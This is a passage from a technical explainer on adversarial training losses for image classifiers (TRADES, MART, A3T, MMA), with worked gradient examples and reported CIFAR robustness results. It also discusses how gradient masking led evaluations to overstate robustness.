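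Suppose the network gives a clean image probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with the first class true, and the attack changes them to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The cross-entropy on the clean image is −log 0.7 = 0.357. The KL divergence is

0.7 · log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.1) = 0.392 − 0.183 + 0 = 0.208

With λ = 6, the loss is 0.357 + 6 · 0.208 = 1.61, and more than three quarters of it comes from the KL term.

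The gradient with respect to each logit of the perturbed image is λ times the difference, perturbed probability minus clean probability. That is 6 · (0.4 − 0.7) = −1.8 for the true class and +1.8 for the second class. Gradient descent therefore raises the true class's logit at x′ and lowers the second class's. The point x′ was on the wrong side of the boundary, and the update pushes the boundary away from the clean image and past x′.

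The KL term also acts on the clean image. For the true class's logit, the cross-entropy contributes −0.30 to the gradient and the KL term contributes +1.47, for a total of +1.17. Taken alone, the clean half of this update makes the network less confident in a correct answer, because KL divergence shrinks when either prediction moves towards the other, and here the clean prediction moves towards the wrong perturbed one. For this image, the KL term outweighs the cross-entropy on the clean logit whenever λ exceeds about 1.2. The same weights produce both predictions, so the net effect on the network depends on how the clean and perturbed halves of the update combine.

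### What λ does to accuracy

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a KL term of zero, just like the constant classifier in the toy example. Only the cross-entropy prevents this outcome, so a larger λ moves training further towards stable predictions at the expense of correct ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten values of λ, including these:

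| λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As λ increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. Between 3 and 5, clean accuracy falls about twice as much as robust accuracy rises. On MNIST, an easier task, raising λ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

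On the larger WideResNet-34-10, raising λ from 1 to 6 increased the natural error by 3.7 points and reduced the boundary error by 11.2 points. Zhang and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10, and 6 has become the usual choice on CIFAR-10. Their λ = 1 network had a clean accuracy of 88.6% and a PGD-20 accuracy of 49.1%, 1.3 and 2.1 points higher than the standard AT model they tested. That model came from a different training run, so the training recipe may explain part of the difference.

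The ranking of the two TRADES networks depended on the attack. Under PGD-20, the λ = 6 network's robust accuracy was 7.5 points higher than the λ = 1 network's, and 1,000 PGD steps barely changed either result. Under a weak run of the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, the λ = 1 network had higher accuracy, at 84.0% against 81.2%. That attack fooled either network on fewer than 5% of images, so its result mostly reflected clean accuracy.

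One way to reduce the drop in clean accuracy is to stop the consistency term from changing the clean prediction. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) studies a related penalty on the distance between a network's internal representations of an image and its perturbed version. The gradient of this penalty often pointed against that of the classification loss, so a step that reduced one increased the other. The paper's remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as a constant so that the penalty changes only the perturbed one. In the three-class example, applying a stop-gradient to the KL term would remove the +1.47 on the clean logit and leave the −1.8 on the perturbed one.

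Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that a network's internal representation should shift in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the label holds. Robustness requires only that the label stay the same within ε, but TRADES also penalises changes in probability that leave the label unchanged, such as a fall in the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The regulariser in *Robust Alignment* averages two perturbed versions of an image, each made from a different random crop or flip, and trains the network's prediction on that average to match the average of its predictions on the two unperturbed versions.

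### When the clean prediction is wrong

The main criticism of TRADES is that its KL term ties the perturbed prediction to the clean one even when the network misclassifies the clean image. The boundary error counts only correctly classified images, but the product f(x)·f(x′) in the bound does not involve the true label, so the derivation drops the condition that the prediction be correct.

If the first two classes in the example are swapped, the clean prediction becomes (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), which is wrong, and the perturbed prediction becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which is right. The KL divergence is still 0.208, and because the attack ignores the label, it may well produce such a perturbation. The gradient on the perturbed image is now +1.8 for the true class, so the update lowers that class's logit even though the prediction there is correct, whereas standard AT would raise it.

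The criticism applies only to the half of the update that acts on the adversarial image. On the clean image, the KL term pulls the wrong prediction towards the correct adversarial one, which reinforces the cross-entropy term. A stop-gradient on the clean prediction would remove this benefit without fixing the adversarial half. The cross-entropy term also corrects many clean predictions during training, which gives the KL term a correct target. How much the problem matters depends on how many training images stay misclassified.

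MART gives the KL term more weight on misclassified images, but it also trains the model to assign the true label to their perturbed versions. A later loss, ARoW, bases the weight on how vulnerable the prediction is to attack.

### Splitting the KL term in two

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL term has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. Write Δ_jk(x) = z_j(x) − z_k(x) for the gap between two logits. The two losses are

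¼ · Σ_j Σ_k p_j(x) p_k(x) · (Δ_jk(x) − Δ_jk(x′))²

−Σ_j p_j(x) · log p_j(x′)

The first is a weighted squared error between the logit gaps of the clean and perturbed images. The second is a cross-entropy that uses the clean probabilities as soft labels. The equivalence holds if training treats the weights p_j(x)p_k(x), the perturbed gaps and the soft labels as constants. The squared error then changes only the clean logits, and the cross-entropy changes only the perturbed ones. After multiplication by λ, the squared error accounts for the +1.47 in the first three-class example, and the cross-entropy accounts for the −1.8.

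The weights determine how much each logit gap matters. With clean probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the gap between the first and second classes has a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the first and third and 0.02 for the second and third. If the network wrongly favours some class, the largest weights go to gaps that involve that class, and these gaps may not involve the true class.

Cui and colleagues changed the squared error in three ways. First, they let it change the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. Second, they raised each weight to the power 0.4, so that weights of 0.14 and 0.02, for example, differ by a factor of about two instead of seven. Third, they computed the weights from the average prediction over all training images with the same true label. A single misclassified image then has little influence on its own weights, and the consistency term again depends on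 the true label.

They tested the changes one after another on CIFAR-100, starting from a strengthened TRADES baseline:

| Consistency term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| Split form, same gradients | 62.5% | 30.2% |
| Squared error also changes perturbed logits | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Plus weights to the power 0.4 | 64.2% | 31.7% |
| Plus class-average weights | 65.8% | 31.9% |

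The first two rows differ only by training noise, so the effect of the first change is also within that noise. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from flattening the weights. Averaging the weights by class mainly raised clean accuracy, by 1.6 points. This is consistent with the idea that wrong clean predictions distort the KL term.

On CIFAR-10 the improvement is smaller. Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million generated images, using an existing recipe and replacing only its KL loss. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 67.3% to 67.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 92.2%, averaged over three runs. Without generated images, their WideResNet-34-10 reached 57.1% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. That comparison is weaker evidence about the loss, because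 their recipe also increased ε gradually.

The new loss still involves a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-100, raising the weight of the squared error from 3 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 67.5% to 65.8% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.3% to 31.9%.

### Runs that only look robust

TRADES resembles an earlier method that researchers abandoned. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) penalized the distance between the logits of an image and those of its perturbed version, and its companion, clean logit pairing, applied the same penalty to random pairs of clean images, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Later analyses, including *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), linked much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking. TRADES compares probabilities instead of logits and attacks the consistency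 term itself, but it also rewards agreement between two outputs of the same network. Training can increase that agreement by making the prediction stable or by making the attack miss perturbations that would change it.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some runs do the latter. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds:

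| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network does better than the regular one on clean accuracy and under PGD, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is about half as high. Square Attack succeeded on far more images than PGD did, which suggests gradient masking.

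Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, they counted these unstable runs out of ten:

| λ | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A small λ, small batches and a high learning rate all make masking more likely. With λ = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, but none were at 0.01. Lowering the learning rate during training helped at λ = 3 but not at λ = 1. All three runs at λ = 1 were unstable, and their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

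TRADES is much safer on CIFAR-10, where only one of 18 runs was unstable at a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. That run used λ = 1, so the usual λ = 6 carries little risk there, but a sweep over smaller values needs testing with more than PGD. The same is true of the low end of Zhang and colleagues' own sweep, where they trained with batches of 128 and tested only with PGD-20.

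Li and colleagues followed one unstable run to see how masking begins. At epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the cross-entropy stayed steady. Around the same time, the gap between training accuracy on clean and perturbed images suddenly shrank. In some epochs, the perturbations even increased accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the training attack and reached a region where gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples.

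PGD accuracy barely moved at that point, but another measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), rose sharply:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x)·g

where g is the gradient of the loss at the attack's final point x′. FOSC is zero if the attack has moved every pixel value to its limit in the direction the gradient indicates. A large value means that, according to the gradient, the attack could still have raised the loss considerably.

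Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update, and the proposed remedy triggers such an update. After each epoch, the training code computes FOSC on validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, the code adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten of the next epoch's roughly 195 batches. The code also never selects a checkpoint whose FOSC is above the threshold. On the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of regular runs, and lowered the misleadingly high PGD-10 accuracy from 27.6% to 24.5%. AWP did not fix the instability, even though it is meant to smooth the loss surface.

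## Training with MART

Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) keeps the KL term of TRADES but also trains the network to assign the perturbed image its true label. It gives the KL term more weight when the network assigns the true class a low probability. Wang and colleagues presented MART at ICLR in 2020 and reported clear gains over TRADES under PGD. Under AutoAttack, however, the published MART networks are less robust than comparable networks trained with the TRADES loss. MART is still a common baseline, for instance in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025).

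### An experiment with two groups of images

MART grew out of an experiment with the eight-layer network described earlier, which reached 87% accuracy on clean training images after standard AT. Wang and colleagues took the 13% of images that it misclassified and an equally large group that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times. Each time they changed the treatment of one group, while all other images went through standard AT with PGD-10. These were the effects on robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255:

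| Change in training | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Large fall | Slight fall |
| One gradient-sign step instead of PGD-10 | Almost no change | Fall |
| KL consistency term added to the loss | Large gain | Smaller gain |

Perturbing misclassified images during training matters a great deal, but the strength of the attack matters very little. A likely reason is that the network is already wrong on these images, so the attack has no boundary to push them across. Wang and colleagues concluded that the way to improve training on these images was to change the loss, not the attack.

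The experiment has two limits. Wang and colleagues chose the groups once, before retraining, so an image in the misclassified group stayed unperturbed even after the new network had learned to classify it. The large fall therefore shows the effect of never perturbing the hardest eighth of the data, which is not the same as leaving images unperturbed only while the network misclassifies them. Misclassified images also tend to be close to the boundary, while many of the correctly classified ones are probably far from it, so the comparison doesn't show whether misclassification itself matters or only closeness to the boundary.

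### From counting errors to a loss

Like TRADES, MART starts from a count of errors. Let h(x) be the predicted label, x′ the perturbed image, and 1[·] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correctly classified image costs 1[h(x′) ≠ y], as in standard AT. A misclassified image has an additional cost, 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)], if the perturbation changes the prediction. Together,

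risk = average of ( 1[h(x′) ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x′)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y] )

For a correctly classified image, h(x) = y, so the additional loss term would just repeat the existing one. For a misclassified image, Wang and colleagues argue that predicting the right label under attack may be too hard a target, since the network gets it wrong even without an attack, and that keeping the prediction stable is a useful second target.

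If the network misclassifies a clean image, an exact attack always leaves it misclassified, so the first term is always 1. The second term is 0 if the perturbed image keeps the same wrong label and 1 if it gets a different wrong label. Oddly, the second term therefore rewards the network for making the same mistake on both images, though the total can reach zero only once the network classifies the clean image correctly.

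In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim describe MART as a hybrid of standard AT and TRADES and object that it has no theoretical explanation. MART's additional loss term is based on the experiment above, not on a bound like the one behind TRADES.

To get a loss that gradient descent can reduce, Wang and colleagues replaced each count with a smooth quantity. Boosted cross-entropy replaces the error on the perturbed image, the KL divergence replaces the change of label, and 1 − p_y(x) replaces the condition that the clean image is misclassified:

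MART(x, y) = −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The first two terms are the boosted cross-entropy. Unlike the TRADES loss, the MART loss has no cross-entropy term for the clean image, so the network learns to classify clean images mostly from their perturbed versions.

The factor 1 − p_y(x) measures lack of confidence in the true class, so it only roughly separates misclassified images from the rest. If the network misclassifies an image, some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so p_y(x) is at most 0.5 and the factor is at least 0.5. But with ten classes, the network can also classify an image correctly with a probability of 0.3, which gives a factor of 0.7. Because the factor is part of the loss, training can reduce the KL term by raising p_y(x) as well as by making the two predictions agree.

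MART's original formula weights the KL term by one minus the true class's probability on the clean image. *A3T* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2022) mistakenly uses the probability on the perturbed image, so the choice of image is worth checking when implementing MART. If an attack lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.4, this mistake doubles the KL term's weight from 0.3 to 0.6.

### The margin term

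The second half of boosted cross-entropy is

−log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′))

The margin term is small when every wrong class has a low probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of the most likely wrong class approaches one. Wang and colleagues added it because they expected the more complicated decision boundary in adversarial training to need a stronger classifier. They describe it as a simple boost that worked well and say other forms could work too.

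With only two classes, the margin term equals the cross-entropy. The single wrong class has probability 1 − p_y, so the term becomes −log(1 − (1 − p_y)) = −log p_y. Boosted cross-entropy is then twice ordinary cross-entropy, and using it has the same effect as halving λ and doubling the whole loss.

With more than two classes, the margin term lies between zero and the cross-entropy. When the true class has a probability of 0.5, the term adds 0.69 to the loss if one wrong class has the other 0.5, but only 0.06 if nine wrong classes share it equally.

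The margin term's gradient affects every logit, not just that of the strongest wrong class. Let r be the strongest wrong class. The gradient is p_r for the logit of r and −p_r · p_j/(1 − p_r) for the logit of every other class j. Gradient descent on this term therefore lowers the logit of r and raises all the others, including those of other wrong classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Cross-entropy lowers every wrong logit, so the two terms have opposite effects on the logits of the weaker wrong classes.

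Like cross-entropy, the margin term can fall without the boundary moving if the network scales up its logits on perturbed images that it already classifies correctly.

### One training step

A training step with MART on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise between −ε and ε to each pixel value to get the starting point x′.
2. Take ten PGD steps of size ε/4 that increase the cross-entropy CE(x′, y), and project x′ back into the permitted range after each.
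3. Compute the predictions p(x) and p(x′).
4. Compute the boosted cross-entropy from p(x′), the KL divergence from both predictions, and the factor 1 − p_y(x) from p(x).
5. Add up the loss, treat x′ as a constant, and update the weights.

The attack is the same as in standard AT, and the final update costs about as much as in TRADES.

The factor 1 − p_y(x) differs from image to image, so the code has to multiply each image's KL divergence by its own factor before averaging. PyTorch's "batchmean" setting, which suits TRADES, averages too early. The code should instead use `reduction="none"`, sum the values over classes, multiply each image's sum by its factor, and then average over images.

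The margin term can also become infinite. In single precision, 1 − p_r rounds to zero once the strongest wrong logit leads all the others by more than about 17. Working from the logits avoids this:

−log(1 − p_r) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − log Σ_{j≠r} exp(z_j)

### Two images worked through

This example uses λ = 6, two images, and three classes, with class 1 as the true class for both images. The network classifies one image correctly until the attack changes the prediction. It misclassifies the other even before the attack, and the attack makes the prediction worse.

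| | Correctly classified image | Misclassified image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Perturbed probabilities | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| Cross-entropy on x′ | −log 0.4 = 0.916 | −log 0.1 = 2.303 |
| Margin term | −log 0.5 = 0.693 | −log 0.2 = 1.609 |
| KL divergence | 0.208 | 0.045 |
| Factor 1 − p_y(x) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weighted KL term | 6 · 0.208 · 0.3 = 0.375 | 6 · 0.045 · 0.8 = 0.217 |
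| Total loss | 1.98 | 4.13 |

Boosted cross-entropy makes up most of the loss in both cases, 81% on the correctly classified image and 95% on the misclassified one. The KL term is smaller on the misclassified image. Its factor is more than twice as large there, but the clean and adversarial predictions differ much less because the network was already wrong before the attack. In TRADES, by contrast, the KL term makes up more than three quarters of the loss on the correctly classified image.

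The gradients show how MART avoids the main criticism of TRADES. On the perturbed version of the misclassified image, boosted cross-entropy contributes −1.30 to the gradient for the true class's logit and the KL term contributes −0.48, so both raise that logit. The KL term helps here because the attack has lowered the true class's probability from 0.2 to 0.1, and moving back toward the clean prediction raises it, even though that prediction is wrong. TRADES doesn't guarantee this because its attack ignores the label and may not lower the true class's probability.

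The KL term is less helpful on the clean images. For the correctly classified image, its gradient for the true logit is +0.18, so it slightly lowers the network's confidence in a correct answer. The total gradient in TRADES was +1.17. For the misclassified image, the gradient is +0.58, which pushes the clean prediction further from the truth, towards the worse perturbed one. MART has no clean cross-entropy to oppose this, but the gradient on the perturbed image is about three times as large in the helpful direction. Since the same weights produce both predictions, the larger gradient will usually outweigh the smaller one.

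### What each part adds

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with parts of the loss removed or replaced, and tracked their robust accuracy under PGD-20 over 100 epochs. Removing the factor 1 − p_y(x), the KL term or both clearly lowered robust accuracy. The factor helped throughout training, while the KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, when it reduced robust overfitting.

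Replacing boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Altinisik and colleagues put the difference at about three points. Computing boosted cross-entropy on clean images instead of perturbed ones led to severe overfitting late in training. Changing the attack to maximise the KL divergence, as in TRADES, brought no benefit.

These results support boosted cross-entropy and the KL term more than they support singling out misclassified images. Removing the factor ends the emphasis on misclassified images, but it also raises the KL term to full strength on every image. For an image with a factor of 0.3, this has the same effect as keeping the factor and raising λ from 6 to 20. A fair test of the factor would lower λ to compensate.

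In another experiment, Wang and colleagues applied the weighted KL term to a randomly chosen 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robust accuracy rose steadily with the share. They took this as evidence for treating misclassified images differently, but because the images were chosen at random, the result shows only that the weighted KL term helps. All of these comparisons also relied on PGD-20, and stronger attacks lower MART's robust accuracy much more than that of TRADES.

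### The original results

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255, MART performed much better than the other methods. The comparison used λ = 5 for MART and λ = 4 for TRADES. "Dynamic" is an earlier method by Wang, Ma, Bailey and others that makes the training attack stronger over time.

| Training | Clean | One gradient-sign step | PGD-20 | CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.44% | 61.89% | 47.55% | 45.98% |
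| MMA | 84.76% | 62.08% | 48.33% | 45.77% |
| Dynamic | 83.33% | 62.47% | 49.40% | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 82.90% | 62.82% | 50.25% | 48.29% |
| MART | 83.07% | 65.65% | 55.57% | 54.87% |

Under PGD-20, MART was 5.3 points more accurate than TRADES and 8.0 points more accurate than standard AT, while its clean accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than standard AT's. The differences were smaller on MNIST (ε = 0.3), where robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 96.5% for MART, 95.3% for MMA, and 94.6% for both TRADES and standard AT. Wang and colleagues suggest that MART gains more on CIFAR-10 because networks misclassify more of its training images.

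They also trained the larger WideResNet-34-10 and reported both the best checkpoint and the last one:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW loss, best | CW loss, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% | 50.73% | 48.47% |
| Dynamic | 84.51% | 55.03% | 51.70% | 51.34% | 49.27% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 53.16% | 51.98% | 51.12% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 57.39% | 54.58% | 54.53% |

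MART leads TRADES under PGD-20 by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint and 4.2 at the last. About half of the final lead therefore comes from MART losing less robustness late in training, and users can get that half by stopping TRADES early, without changing the loss. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest test accuracy under the given attack, so the best-checkpoint figures are somewhat optimistic for every method.

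Switching the attack from PGD-20 to the CW loss lowered MART's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points on ResNet-18. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, the same switch lowered its best robust accuracy by 4.0 points and cut its lead over TRADES from 6.6 points to 2.6.

### Adding unlabelled images

MART can also use images without labels. A network trained in the ordinary way first labels each one, and the MART loss is then computed as if that label were true. The total loss is the sum over the labelled images plus a weight γ times the sum over the unlabelled ones.

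Wang and colleagues compared this version of MART with two existing methods, robust self-training (RST) and UAT++, using extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. RST uses the TRADES loss, and UAT++ adds a KL term to the cross-entropy on perturbed images.

| Training | Clean, 100,000 extra images | Robust, 100,000 extra images | Clean, 500,000 extra images | Robust, 500,000 extra images |
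|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 86.04% | 59.41% | 86.21% | 62.76% |
| RST | 88.24% | 59.60% | 89.70% | 63.10% |
| MART | 86.68% | 61.88% | 86.30% | 65.04% |

The networks were a WideResNet-34-8 for the smaller set and a WideResNet-28-10 for the larger one, and the attacks took 20 steps. MART's robust accuracy was about two points higher than RST's in both cases, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 and 3.4 points lower.

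Some of the assigned labels are wrong, which may be a weakness of this version. If the network gives a wrong label y a low probability, 1 − p_y(x) is high, so MART gives the KL term more weight on that image. It also still trains the perturbed version of the image on the wrong label.

### MART against TRADES under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues released their code with three trained networks, so others could test MART without retraining it. Ma and colleagues included a MART WideResNet in their study of 17 defences. Ma and Bailey are authors of both papers, so this was not a test by rivals. For MART and TRADES, the study found the following robust accuracies at ε = 8/255:

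| Attack | MART | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 83.62% | 84.92% |
| PGD, 100 steps, five restarts | 55.84% | 54.98% |
| CW loss | 56.09% | 55.07% |
| PGD from diversified starting points | 53.43% | 54.83% |
| Untargeted APGD on DLR | 52.90% | 53.66% |
| Margin decomposition | 51.50% | 52.74% |
| PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn | 51.00% | 52.61% |
| AutoAttack | 50.94% | 52.54% |

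MART's robust accuracy is 0.9 points higher than that of TRADES under PGD but 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack. It falls by 4.9 points between the two attacks, twice as much as that of TRADES. MART also has lower clean accuracy, so on these two networks TRADES is better both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

The intermediate attacks give some idea of what PGD misses. MART keeps its lead when the attack replaces cross-entropy with the logit-margin (CW) loss. It loses that lead when the attack starts from points chosen to produce varied logits, which lowers MART's robust accuracy by 2.4 points and barely changes that of TRADES. An attack that targets each wrong class separately finds nearly all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. So for many images, gradient-based attacks can find adversarial examples against the MART network, but not when they combine an ordinary starting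 point with an untargeted loss.

Imbalanced gradients may explain part of this. Ma and colleagues measured the imbalance at pixel values where raising the wrong logit and lowering the true one require opposite changes. They split these values into two groups by which effect is stronger, added up the size of the gradient in each group, and divided the larger sum by the smaller. The ratio was higher for MART than for two of the six models they judged to have imbalanced gradients. But margin decomposition lowered MART's robust accuracy by only 1.4 points more than the best of the other untargeted attacks, which is below their two-point threshold. They note that the ratio can fall during an attack, so a high starting value doesn't necessarily make the attack fail.

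A second test gives almost the same figure for MART. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports 51.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-34-10 whose clean, PGD and CW figures exactly match those in the MART paper. Its best PGD-20 accuracy, 58.6%, therefore overstated its robustness by 7.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for TRADES. The paper's standard AT network, whose checkpoint was also chosen for robustness, reached 52.6%, more than MART.

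Altinisik and colleagues report a higher accuracy for the released MART network, 55.7% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 83.62%, the same as in Ma and colleagues' test, so both probably tested the same network. If so, the lower figure is closer to the true robust accuracy, since any measured value is an upper bound. The higher figure is also suspiciously close to the 55.8% that Ma and colleagues measured with PGD.

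The reversal is larger when the networks also train on unlabelled images. According to a copy of the AutoAttack project's results on Ecosyste.ms, the robust accuracy of the MART WideResNet-28-10 falls from a reported 65.0% to 56.3%, while that of the RST network with the same architecture falls from 62.5% to 59.5%. MART's reported lead of 2.5 points therefore becomes a deficit of 3.2, and RST's clean accuracy is also 2.2 points higher. Both networks are far less robust than the first-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a much larger WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images, which has 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

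### Why the original checks missed it

Wang and colleagues tested MART for gradient masking. PGD-20 was stronger than a single gradient-sign step, with robust accuracy of 55.6% under PGD-20 and 65.7% under the single step. They also attacked the MART network with PGD-20 examples made on a separately trained ResNet-50, and its accuracy was 82.7%. Attacks that used the network's own gradients were therefore much stronger, as expected without gradient masking.

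Neither check could have found the problem, because both test whether the gradients carry useful information, and on a MART network they do. The examples made on another network were also weak against every defence in the comparison, leaving accuracies between 80% and 83%. An attack this weak would reveal masking only if PGD had almost completely failed.

The remaining check used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. It estimates them by comparing the network's outputs at many slightly different inputs. Wang and colleagues found that SPSA did not lower accuracy further than PGD did and concluded that MART had no gradient masking. Wu, Xia and Wang later ran SPSA on several methods, which makes it possible to compare the gaps:

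| Training | PGD-20 | SPSA | Difference | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 56.10% | 61.40% | 5.3 points | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 56.33% | 61.10% | 4.8 points | 53.08% |
| MART | 58.56% | 58.90% | 0.3 points | 51.10% |

MART narrowly passes the check that SPSA is no stronger than PGD. SPSA is about five points weaker than PGD on the other two networks, but the two attacks are nearly equal on MART. The three methods also rank differently under SPSA than under PGD, with MART last, as it is under AutoAttack. A pass/fail check misses these differences, so it is better to compare the gap between SPSA and PGD with the gap on a network trained by standard AT.

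### The opposing view: A3T

Wang and colleagues found that training must perturb misclassified images, but Altinisik and colleagues argue that perturbing them in the usual way causes overfitting. The usual attack moves a correctly classified image towards the boundary and often across it. A misclassified image is already on the wrong side, so the same attack moves it deeper into another class's region. Training then has to give that point its true label, which a large network can do only by bending the boundary sharply around it.

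In Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training (A3T), PGD increases the cross-entropy for the label that the network currently predicts on the clean image, rather than for the true label. The two labels are the same for a correctly classified image, so the attack is unchanged. PGD moves a misclassified image away from its wrong prediction. The weight update still uses the true label and ordinary cross-entropy.

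Suppose the boundary is the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 and the true class is on the side where the sum exceeds 1. The point (0.4, 0.5) has a sum of 0.9, so the classifier gets it wrong. With ε = 0.03, the usual attack moves it to (0.37, 0.47), where the sum is 0.84. A3T moves it to (0.43, 0.53), where the sum is 0.96, close to the boundary. Altinisik and colleagues prove that for a linear model with two classes, the point A3T produces is never further from the boundary than the one the usual attack produces. The guarantee doesn't hold with ten classes, since moving a point away from one wrong class may move it toward another.

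They see the KL term in MART as a partial repair. In their account, boosted or ordinary cross-entropy creates the hard examples, and the KL term then softens their effect by encouraging the network to keep its wrong prediction around the same image. To compare the two ways of treating misclassified images, they trained MART with ordinary cross-entropy on WideResNet-34-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last |
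|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 87.30% | 52.68% | 49.31% |
| MART with ordinary cross-entropy | 84.24% | 56.27% | 52.22% |
| A3T | 88.98% | 54.59% | 52.39% |

A3T has 4.7 points more clean accuracy than this version of MART. Its robust accuracy is 1.7 points lower at the best checkpoint and about the same at the last one. The gain over standard AT is less certain because the standard AT figures are identical to those in the MART paper, so they probably come from a different training run.

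Altinisik and colleagues report 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for A3T. They also report 55.6%, with 87.8% clean accuracy, for a version that adds label smoothing, a margin loss and a separate ε for each image. By these figures, even basic A3T would be more robust than MART, for which Ma and colleagues measured 50.9%, and more accurate on clean images. However, Altinisik and colleagues' AutoAttack figure for MART appears to be almost five points too high. If the cause was how they ran the attack, their A3T results may be too high as well.

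The evidence on overfitting is mixed. On an artificial dataset with 32 training points, A3T classified 83.6% of clean points correctly, 1.2 points more than standard AT, which fits the argument. But on CIFAR-10, A3T's PGD-20 accuracy still drops 2.2 points between its best and last checkpoints. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that misclassified images are not the main cause of robust overfitting, so their case is mostly about clean accuracy.

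A3T's results seem to contradict the experiment behind MART, in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy. A3T makes these images easier to classify than the originals, yet it maintains its robust accuracy. The two results may be compatible because A3T chooses each perturbation based on the network's current prediction, so it returns to the ordinary attack once the network has learned to classify the image. In the MART experiment, the selected images stayed unperturbed throughout training.

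## Training with MMA

Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA) changes how far the attack moves each image, whereas MART and A3T keep the same ε for every image and change the loss or the direction of the attack. For each image that the network classifies correctly, MMA looks for the nearest point where the prediction changes and trains the network on that point, which pushes the boundary away. It leaves an image unperturbed while the network misclassifies it. Ding and colleagues presented MMA at ICLR in 2020 and found it slightly more robust than standard AT at ε = 8/255 and clearly more robust at larger ε. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered its measured robust accuracy at 8/255 by 5.7 percentage points, to below that of an older standard AT network.

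### The objective

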